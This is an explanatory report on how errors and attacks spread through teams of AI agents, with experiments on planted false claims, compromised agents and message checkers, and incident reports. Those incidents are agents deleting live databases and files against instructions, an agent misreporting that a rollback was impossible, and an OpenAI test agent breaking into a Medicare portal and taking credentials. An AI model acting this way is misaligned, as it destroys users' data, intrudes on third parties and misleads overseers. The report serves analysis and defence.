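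In the leaderboard data, models from the same company tended to agree more on wrong answers, and models with the same basic design did too on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the fitted results imply about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Two strong models from different companies may therefore add less protection than their separate scores suggest.

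Models that share errors are also less reliable at checking each other's work. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Models weaker than the grader scored higher than they deserved, because wrong answers they shared with it were marked correct. The effect was often larger when the grader and the other model came from the same company.

However, the agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't show how often a second model fails when the first one does, so it can't be used as the correlation in the voting formulas. A vote to approve or reject a deletion has only one wrong answer, so two agents that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure there is how often both are wrong about the same deletion.

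Some of the agreement may also come from the exams rather than the models. Many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, which two models could pick without sharing any unusual flaw, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, studied 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models agreed on the same "wrong" answer. On six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Accurate models may agree more partly because bad questions make up a larger share of the few they get wrong. But bad questions are too uncommon to explain most of the agreement. Bradley found that every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

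In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten families of benchmarks. Their measure of correlated failure corrects for tempting wrong answers and also counts questions that only one of the two models got wrong. A pair scores 0 if its models share wrong answers as often as their error rates and the tempting answers predict, and 1 if they share them as often as possible.

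Tieman and Markou wanted to know whether a company could identify models that fail separately, even if it didn't know how developers had built them. They gave each model 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 answers to each, and ran the text through a compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the models probably produce text in similar ways. Tieman and Markou then repeated the compression with the characters shuffled and used the results to remove similarities that came only from which characters the models used.

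Correlated failure averaged 0.167 in the band of pairs with the most similar text and 0.086, or 48% lower, in the band with the least similar text. Comparing the meaning of the answers didn't help predict correlated failure, which was about 0.14 for pairs with the most similar meanings and for those with the least similar.

Choosing models that write differently may reduce shared failures, but it probably won't eliminate them, because even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance. Textual difference also can't reliably predict how often a particular pair will fail together, since its rank correlation with shared failure was only −0.22 after accounting for accuracy and meaning. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a vote, and none of their models used tools.

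### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable programs by having several people write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing them with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

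Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The published counts also show how this would have affected a vote. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests. If two failures are enough to defeat a vote of three, a vote among three randomly chosen programs would have failed about 37 times in a million, compared with about once if their failures had been independent. The vote would still have been about 19 times more reliable than a single program, but the standard formula would have predicted that it was more than 600 times more reliable.

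The students had made some of the same mistakes in reasoning. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities.

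Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. They concluded only that voting may work less well than the formula predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

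A repeat of the experiment with AI agents produced a similar result. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 cases of programs failing together among 48 written by agents, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The failures remained similar even when different agents wrote the programs in different programming languages. Majority voting still reduced the number of failures considerably.

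The agents' shared mistakes mostly came from a few weaknesses in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought their own specification was clear and blamed the students' reasoning. The result for agents is useful because a company can rewrite an unclear instruction. If an instruction to "remove inactive customers" doesn't define "inactive", adding a definition might help, but adding more agents to the vote won't help much.

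### From exam answers to destructive actions

Most of the evidence on correlated failures comes from exam questions. In an exam, a model has to choose an answer even when it is unsure, and nothing happens if it is wrong. An agent that is about to delete a folder can look for a backup, ask somebody or leave the folder alone. These options could make serious mistakes rarer and less correlated than wrong exam answers. But agents in the same company may read the same misleading file, which would make them fail together more often than models taking an exam. Exam answers also have no equivalent of a backup, so the results don't show which failures someone could repair.

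Rare failures could also be more correlated than common ones, because testing may be worse at removing the faults that agents share. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggested that ordinary testing may catch one person's slips more easily than mistakes that many people make. Suppose nine in ten of an agent's faults are unique to it and one in ten is shared with other agents. If testing removes 90% of the unique faults but only half of the shared ones, shared faults will make up about 36% of those that remain. The agent is much more reliable than before, but a vote among agents now helps less with its remaining failures.

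A company can't easily check whether this has happened. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers can show that a vote of three programs fails less than once in a billion decisions only by showing that each pair fails together less often than that, which takes billions of trials. If engineers instead assume that the programs fail independently, the vote may fail far more often than they expect, up to about a million times more often in one of Butler and Finelli's examples.

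Before a company relies on three agents to approve an irreversible deletion, it needs a reason besides a good test record to believe that they won't all be wrong together. One such reason would be that each agent checks a different source of information.

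## Controlled experiments: how one agent's error spreads through a team

The formulas for many agents treat the agents' failures as either independent or due to a shared cause. But agents in a team read each other's output, so one agent's failure can cause another's. Suppose an agent wrongly reports that a folder of customer records has a backup. The next agent might copy the claim into its own report, check it and correct it, or rely on it and delete the folder.

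We can't use a formula to calculate how often each of these happens, so researchers measure it by running teams of agents on test tasks. Some give the same tasks to teams with different layouts, and others plant an error and follow it. The exam results showed that models can make the same mistakes without communicating. In these experiments, errors can also spread through messages.

### Five layouts with the same resources

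*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. (This is not the Kim who studied shared exam errors.) The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested 260 configurations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks covered web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks.

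Every configuration had the same instructions and tools, and about the same amount of computation. The members of a team therefore had to share the computation that a single agent could use alone. Most teams had three or four agents.

| Layout | How the agents work together | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1 |
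| Independent | Agents work separately, and a final step combines their answers | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All agents read and debate each other's work | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, who also exchange some messages directly | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator hands out the work and checks what comes back | 46.3% | 4.4 |

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Their agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations at the same time. In Minecraft, independent teams lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Each crafting step changes what is left for the next, so little of the work can be divided between agents. *Towards a science of scaling agent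 systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), which summarises an earlier version with 180 configurations, draws the same contrast between parallel and sequential work.

Trace-level error amplification estimates how much errors compound during a run, based on the text the agents produce. A single agent counts as 1. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between independent teams (17.2) and teams with an orchestrator (4.4) to the orchestrator's checking, which can catch some mistakes before they reach the combined answer. In an independent team, each agent's mistakes go straight into that answer.

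The largest factor, 17.2 for independent teams, is better understood as a sign that nothing corrected the agents' mistakes than as a ratio of wrong answers. A single agent already failed 53% of the tasks, so 17 times as many failures would be impossible. Independent teams failed 63%, about 1.2 times as many, and centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent. The factor can't come from agents copying each other either, because agents in an independent team don't read each other's work.

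Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict how often each configuration would succeed. It explained about 37% of the variation (R² = 0.373) in configurations left out of the fitting, while a simpler formula with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. Error amplification had no clear effect by itself once the formula included the other measures. Coordination overhead seemed to matter more, and a centralised team took about 28 turns for work that a single agent did in seven. The formula was more useful for ranking layouts, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases.

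The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Extra agents generally stopped helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. Today's models would pass that mark on more of these benchmarks, so extra agents would probably help less on them. On harder work, where a single agent still fails most of the time, teams may help as much as before.

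### How a planted error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured copying directly. They put one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved, into the first agent's instructions. At each step they measured the share of agents that had adopted it. An agent counted as having adopted it if its output repeated or relied on the statement, but not if it mentioned the statement only to reject it.

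The experiments covered six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted the error, and having a reviewer on the team didn't reliably prevent this. The team's layout mainly affected how fast the error spread. In a chain, it advanced one agent at a time. In a star, where a coordinator exchanges messages with all the workers, it jumped to the whole team once the coordinator adopted it. In a mesh, where all agents read each other's messages, it reached nearly everyone within three steps. A chain gives people more time to notice an error but doesn't stop it from spreading.

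Xie and colleagues describe the spread in the same way as an infection. Let β be the chance that reading one agent's output passes the error on, and δ the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. If β is 37% and an agent reads three others that have all adopted the error, it adopts the error with probability

1 − (1 − 0.37)³ ≈ 75%

An error that starts small will grow if

βρ(A) > δ

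The matrix A records which agents read which others. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the layout feeds agents' output back to them. This ρ is unrelated to Christiano's ρ, which is the most harm one decision can do. When n agents all read each other, ρ(A) is n − 1. In a team of five, ρ(A) is 4, so with a β of 10%, an error grows unless each agent has at least a 40% chance of dropping it in each round.

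The agents in the experiment fell far short of that. Xie and colleagues' best estimate of δ was 2.5% for the mesh and lower for the other layouts, so agents almost never dropped an error they had adopted. At these values, any layout in which an agent's output can return to it is above the threshold.

In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the threshold suggests that errors won't grow, but they can still travel the length of the chain. If each handoff has a 92% chance of passing an error on, as estimated for chains, the error survives five handoffs about 66% of the time. A company shouldn't assume a chain is safe just because it falls below the threshold, which Xie and colleagues call a heuristic rather than a calibrated measure of risk.

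The 100% figures also depend on how authoritative the false claim appeared. A false claim sent as an ordinary message rarely corrupted the team's final result. When the researchers presented it as company policy, it corrupted the result in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. An agent's mistake in an ordinary message may therefore spread much less than a mistake in its instructions.

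### Shared input and single agents

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared errors that reach every agent with errors that reach only one. They used three versions of Qwen, a family of open models, in six team layouts. The agents answered questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

A factual error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six layouts, compared with about 2 to 4 points for an error that only one agent received. In one mesh team, an error in the shared input cut accuracy from 38% to 8%. Such an error is a common cause of failure because it reaches every agent. When only one agent receives an error, the others still have the correct facts and can outvote that agent or correct it.

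These small losses are consistent with the 100% infection rates because Xie and colleagues counted agents that adopted a statement, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers. Xie and colleagues also put the error in the instructions of the agent whose work all the others built on.

Yu and colleagues developed REPA to predict the spread from measurements of individual agents. They run a team with and without a planted error, then estimate how much of the error gets into each agent's input and how much of that appears in its output. They combine these estimates along the routes that messages take. For example, if one agent passes on 80% of an error and the next passes on 50%, that route carries 40% of the error to the final answer. A second route that carried 20% would bring the total to 60%. The full method tracks four types of error, because an agent may turn one type into another.

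REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking from least to most affected. A regression that went directly from the initial error to the final answer scored 0.47. On ErrPropBench-10, a wider test with 1,500 questions in ten settings, REPA's correlation averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the effects. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. Yu and colleagues say the scores measure responses to planted errors, not the probability that a task fails. A company could use REPA to find its most vulnerable layout, but not to estimate the chance of a failure.

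### Harm beyond the agent under attack

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, built a simulated finance company with seven specialist agents, including ones for risk, fraud, compliance and customer service. A final step approves or rejects actions such as transfers. The researchers ran each request twice from the same database, once normally and once under attack, and scored how far each agent's output differed between the runs. Local harm is the total for the agents under attack, and global harm is the total for all the agents that took part. They then calculated

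harm amplification = global harm / local harm

Without any defence, the averages were:

| Type of attack | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Attacks that succeeded | Damage score (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent is compromised | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 | 58% | 0.18 |
| Several agents collude | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 | 69% | 0.30 |
| Shared information is misleading | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 71% | 0.33 |
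| The attack is delayed or persists in memory | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 | 60% | 0.49 |

One compromised agent produced by far the highest amplification, but the lowest global harm and the least damage. Its amplification ratio is high because the local harm is small. When several agents are under attack, more of the harm counts as local from the start. A company that ranked threats by amplification would put the least damaging type of attack first.

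"Harm" is also too strong a word for what the two totals measure. The score counts changes in wording as well as changes in numbers, names and verdicts, so an agent that phrased the same correct answer differently in the second run would raise it.

Attacks succeeded far more often when the compromised agent was the risk assessor (88%) than when it was the financial analyst (44%) or customer service (42%). Other agents use a risk rating as evidence when they judge whether a request is legitimate, so an agent meant to make the system safer can be the most dangerous one if it is compromised.

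### Errors that end with a sub-agent

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) studies records of past runs rather than running an experiment. One part examines how often an agent misunderstands a brief, the instructions another agent gives it. It uses 1,012 runs from five frameworks, which other researchers had marked for coordination failures. The marks show whether a run contained such a failure, but not which brief caused it.

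He assumed that briefs go wrong independently of one another, so the formula for n agents also applies to n briefs. After allowing for each framework's background failure rate, He estimated that 6.1% of briefs go off target. At that rate, a run with 17 briefs has a 66% chance of at least one going off target.

This evidence is observational, and most of it comes from one framework, Magentic, because the number of briefs varied too little in most of the others. More briefs may not have caused the failures. Agents may send more briefs as they retry in a run that is already going badly, in which case the estimate of one in sixteen is too high.

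He also argues that sub-agents can protect the top agent from errors. When a sub-agent finishes its one task and ends, its working memory is discarded, including any errors. The top agent's memory lasts for the whole job, so an error there can affect everything that follows. Suppose a job produces 100 findings, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the top agent reads them all, the probability that it avoids every error is 0.99^100, or 37%. If ten sub-agents each summarise ten findings and each summary has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability is 0.99^10, or 90%.

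He didn't measure this benefit, which follows from the assumption that a summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If each summary instead repeats any error in its ten findings, it is wrong 9.6% of the time, and the top agent's chance of avoiding every error falls back to 37%. The benefit therefore depends on sub-agents noticing errors or happening to leave them out.

Summaries also leave out correct information. In He's data, an agent that received a single search result included it in its next message 57% of the time, though it may not have needed the results it left out. He estimates that a two-level team keeps about 54% of the findings that one agent reading everything would keep.

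An error disappears with a sub-agent only if the sub-agent hasn't acted on it. If a sub-agent deletes a folder of records because it wrongly believes the folder has a backup, the false belief disappears when the sub-agent ends, but the records are still gone.

### When everyone depends on the coordinator

A coordinator can catch its workers' errors, but its own errors reach all of them. Xie and colleagues tested this by planting the false statement in different places in two star-shaped teams:

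| Framework | Infection rate when the error starts with the coordinator | When it starts with a worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

This fits the low amplification that Kim and colleagues found in centralised teams. Suppose ten workers each make a serious error 1% of the time. Without a coordinator, the chance of at least one error is 9.6%. A coordinator that catches 90% of these errors and makes its own 1% of the time lowers the total to about 2%. Half of that risk comes from the coordinator, so even perfect workers would only reduce the total to 1%.

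A coordinator can also fail because it doesn't receive the information it needs. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. With these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Almost all of the flat teams' advantage came from faults in the handover of evidence to the agent that checks the work or makes the decision. In a flat team, that agent could often get the evidence by another route.

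Switching to a flat layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%. But a second route didn't help when the same fault affected every route.

About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message was missing, the share rose to 76%, because what remained still looked like a normal message. If an agent reports that a folder is safe to delete "once the backup finishes" and the condition gets lost, the recipient has no reason to wait.

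Flat teams can have a single point of failure too, because their agents may all read the same files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which malicious content in shared material reached 60% to 80% of agents over up to eight handoffs.

### Stopping an error between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a program that checks messages between the agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It forwards those that match and sends contradictory ones back to be rewritten. For claims it can't settle this way, the fast setting only adds a warning label, while the strict setting checks them all against outside evidence.

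The researchers tested it on three frameworks with three ways of presenting a false claim:

| Defence | Runs whose final result was free of the error | Runs with a usable, error-free result | Tokens per usable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Message checker, fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Message checker, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
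| AGrail, an existing message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, so the number of tokens indicates the cost. AGrail kept the error out of most final results, but usually left the team without a usable result. That is a poor outcome for routine work, but it may be the right one when the alternative is an irreversible deletion.

The message checker did worst on LangGraph. When the false claim was presented as company policy, the fast setting kept the error out of only 58% of the results. When it was presented as an urgent security fix, even the strict setting kept the error out of only 77%. The researchers had also built a knowledge base for the checker to consult, which a company might not have.

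Finding errors barely helped without the power to block them. When the researchers switched off blocking, 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

Rahman and colleagues tested a checker called IntegrityGuard, which compares each agent's report with the record of what its tools returned before other agents see the report. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 58% to 25% when one agent was compromised, and from 71% to 5% when shared information was misleading. But it also stopped many legitimate requests. The share that went through fell from 97–100% to 60–88%, depending on the type of attack.

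The amplification factor can mislead here as well. When the financial analyst was the compromised agent, IntegrityGuard cut the factor from 3.4 to 1.5, but only because local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36 while global harm stayed at 0.55. The fall in successful attacks from 44% to 6% is better evidence that the checker helps.

Once an error has spread, people need to find where it started. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a team and used REPA to look for it. REPA identified the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose own work had changed most. In a related test, repairing one agent chosen by REPA raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to a healthy team's 32%. Such a repair improves the team's later answers but doesn't reverse anything the agents have already done.

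### From wrong answers to catastrophic actions

The experiments don't show that rare catastrophic actions multiply in the same way as common errors. Most of the experiments scored wrong answers, adopted statements or changes in output, which were common enough to measure in a few hundred runs. If one action in a million is catastrophic, the results don't justify multiplying that rate by 17.2 for an independent team or by 3.91 for a team with one compromised agent.

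The experiments that planted errors also began after something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often that happens. For a false belief to cause a catastrophe, it has to arise, reach an agent that can do irreversible harm, and lead that agent to act. Suppose a false belief about backups arises in one job in 1,000, reaches an agent with permission to delete records half the time, and leads to a wrong deletion in 1% of those cases. The chance of a catastrophe is then

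0.001 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 in 200,000 jobs

The experiments mainly help estimate the second of these numbers. If a message checker lowered it from 50% to 5%, the risk would fall to one in two million jobs. Removing the agent's permission to delete records would lower the risk further, however far the false belief spread.

The number of agents that adopt an error matters most when many of them can do separate damage. Suppose an orchestrator wrongly tells 1,000 agents that their records have backups. If only one agent can delete anything, at most one deletion can follow. If each agent can delete a different customer's only records, the mistake could destroy all 1,000 sets.

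A recoverable error can also become harder to repair as it spreads, because people have to find every agent and file that relied on it. Xie and colleagues found that an average of one round of contaminated work had built up before a correction at step two of a job, and 3.9 rounds before a correction at step six. This mostly shows that contaminated work accumulates until someone steps in, not that agents come to resist correction more.

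HARP came closest to testing harmful actions, since its agents could send money to the wrong account. But the transfers were simulated, and the researchers reset the database between runs. HARP measured how often an attack succeeded, but not whether a bank could have recovered the money.

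## Incident reports: what deployed agents have destroyed or disclosed, and what was restored

The researchers could reset the database of HARP's simulated finance company after each run, but a company whose agent deletes real data needs a copy the agent didn't reach and someone who can restore it. Incident reports are useful for learning what people recovered after a failure, which most experiments leave out, though we can't learn much from them about how often agents fail.

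### PocketOS: a live database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written that weekend, PocketOS founder Jer Crane described how it happened.

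The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate area for trying out changes. When some login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume that held the live database.

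The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept PocketOS's backups on the same volume, so they seemed to be gone too. The most recent backup Crane could still use was three months old.

If a backup is on the same volume as the original, one deletion can destroy both. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that somebody wrongly deletes a given volume. If the backup is on a second volume and the two deletions are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If both are on one volume, it is one in 1,000, the same as with no backup. Crane argues that a backup on the same volume protects against none of the failures that matter. This slightly overstates the point, because the backup would still help if an agent garbled some records without deleting the volume.

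On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the offices had no record of who they were. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the rental businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Businesses that had signed up recently were missing from the restored database but were still being billed by the payment company Stripe, a mismatch Crane expected to take weeks to fix. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything.

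Early coverage, such as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, repeated this account. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, but that was not the final outcome.

On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had been in touch and that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Two days later, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirmed this on the company's blog, writing in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was "back up with all their data". Both companies say that Railway restored the database, about three days after the agent deleted it, but only Railway has said that nothing was missing.

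Abdelwahab also explained that the agent's request had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway separately keeps off-site copies of every customer's data in case of fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab didn't say which copy Railway used. In either case, Crane had no way to reach a recent copy, so for most of that weekend only Railway could recover the data.

A hosting company's customers can't count on such a rescue. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, asked the company to look for an off-site copy of a different deleted database. The customer had made no backups and had to cite the PocketOS case to argue for a search.

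Railway restored the reservations, but the rental businesses had already spent a Saturday without them. PocketOS probably also had to merge the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered into the old one in the meantime. Still, the company kept its data and its business. If Railway had found no copy, three months of records would have been lost, except for what people could piece together from emails and payments.

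Railway erased the volume at once because the agent's request came from a program. If a person had deleted the volume from the dashboard, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing it. The company has since added the same delay to requests sent by programs.

Crane and Railway disagree about who was to blame for the token's broad permissions. Crane says Railway gave every token full power over a customer's account. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the website didn't make clear which one to choose. Neither disputes that the agent deleted the volume without anyone asking it to.

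When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. Much of the news coverage focused on this reply, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can give a plausible but false explanation of its own behaviour. Either way, the agent could have looked up which systems used the volume before deleting it.

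### Replit: an agent that was wrong about the damage

In July 2025 software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs programs from plain-language instructions. The agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent wasn't supposed to change anything without approval. The agent later wrote that it had run commands without permission and destroyed months of work "in seconds".

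The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin then reported on X that it had worked. The agent may not have known what the service could restore, rather than intending to deceive anyone. If Lemkin had believed it, the loss could have become permanent.

Lemkin and Crane both had good reason at first to think their data was gone, because the agent had told Lemkin so and Crane had seen a screen that showed no backups. Neither the agent's statement nor the screen reliably indicated what could be restored. The opposite mistake, a false report of a working backup, would be more dangerous.

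### 48,000 files deleted through folder links

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The developer had asked it to repair software for analysing historical stock-option prices, and had told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone.

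Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but pointed to the developer's live files elsewhere on the computer. When the agent cleared out the old copy, it followed the junctions and deleted the live files.

The cleanup removed about 55,550 files but should have removed only about 7,300. If it ran at a steady speed, someone who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost about 4,700 live files. A single mistake about the junctions caused the loss of 48,218 live files, so the cleanup is one dangerous action in a count of chances to do irreversible harm.

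The developer used Git, a program that stores earlier versions of a project, but kept Git's records on the same computer, and the agent destroyed most of them too. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer restore their contents. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* points out that Claude Code's undo feature doesn't cover files the agent deletes through the command line.

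The developer had no copy on another machine and reported no recovery. Some Reddit users suggested file-recovery software or the copies that Windows sometimes keeps, so the developer may have recovered part of the work later. The only source for this case is one person's post, which is no longer online.

The agent in this case stopped and told the developer that it had broken something. Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and may make things worse, whereas a person stops and asks for help. Telling the developer quickly can be valuable when there is a backup to restore or a deletion to cancel, but here there was apparently neither.

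### The missing season of a television show

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the new season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and the agent had deleted everything, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work.

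TV4 changed its explanation, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The broadcaster first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own, and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. TV4 later announced that it had investigated and found "the human factor" at Mastiff to blame, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

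These statements don't quite rule out an agent, because TV4 could still call it human error if an employee gave an agent too much access or a careless instruction. But the agent's role is unproven, since the only evidence for it comes from sources whose names and knowledge nobody outside the newspaper can check. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* found no reports of what the agent's job was, and nobody has said how long the deletion took.

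The case is more useful as evidence about recovery, because the failed backup would have done just as much damage if a person had deleted the files. Mastiff still has the raw footage, so its editors can re-edit the season, but that is compensation rather than a rollback. The new edit won't be identical, the work will cost a great deal, and nobody can restore the November premiere.

### Where the surviving copies were

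| Case | What survived | Who restored it | What stayed lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | A backup at the hosting company | Railway, after about three days | A weekend of normal business for its customers |
| Replit | An earlier version of the database | Lemkin, with the service's rollback | Nothing major that Lemkin reported |
| 48,000 files | No usable copy that the developer reported | Nobody, as far as the reports go | The files and most of their stored history |
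| *The Challenge Sverige* | The raw footage | Editors, by repeating the work | Several hundred days of work and the planned premiere |

Recovery depended on whether a recent copy existed somewhere the deletion couldn't reach, not on how much was deleted. PocketOS recovered the data its whole business ran on, while one developer apparently didn't get back a private project. The backup also has to work, and Mastiff didn't discover that its backup had failed until it needed to restore from it.

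Instructions did not stop three of the agents from deleting live data. Lemkin had forbidden changes, the developer had told Claude Code to leave the live files alone, and Crane says that PocketOS's project rules banned destructive commands. Claude Code may have broken its instruction by mistake, because the live files looked like part of the test copy.

### The Medicare breach: what an OpenAI agent saw

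Restoring a backup can't reverse a disclosure. An OpenAI agent caused such a disclosure in June 2026 when it broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, Medicare.

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It broke in and copied data between about four and five in the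 morning, Australian time.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to OpenAI's account, reproduced by IT-Online, the agent ran commands on the service, retrieved internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics that don't identify anyone, and wrote some files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

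ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the portal doesn't hold private information about individuals, so the agent couldn't have copied any from it. This is a better reason to believe that patients' records were safe than OpenAI's failure to find evidence of access. Stolen credentials could in principle have opened other systems, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the evidence so far showed no wider breach of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

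In its first email to Services Australia, on 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed any credentials. Its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. This was probably the most important item to get right, because the agency could make stolen credentials useless by changing them, but only once it knew they had been taken.

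OpenAI's agents also retrieved material from three other Australian bodies:

| Organisation | What the agents retrieved |
| --- | --- |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Settings, logs and information about the website, but no individuals' crime records |
| Victorian Department of Health | Settings of a reporting system and aggregate survey results, some of which may have been open to the public |
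| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public already |

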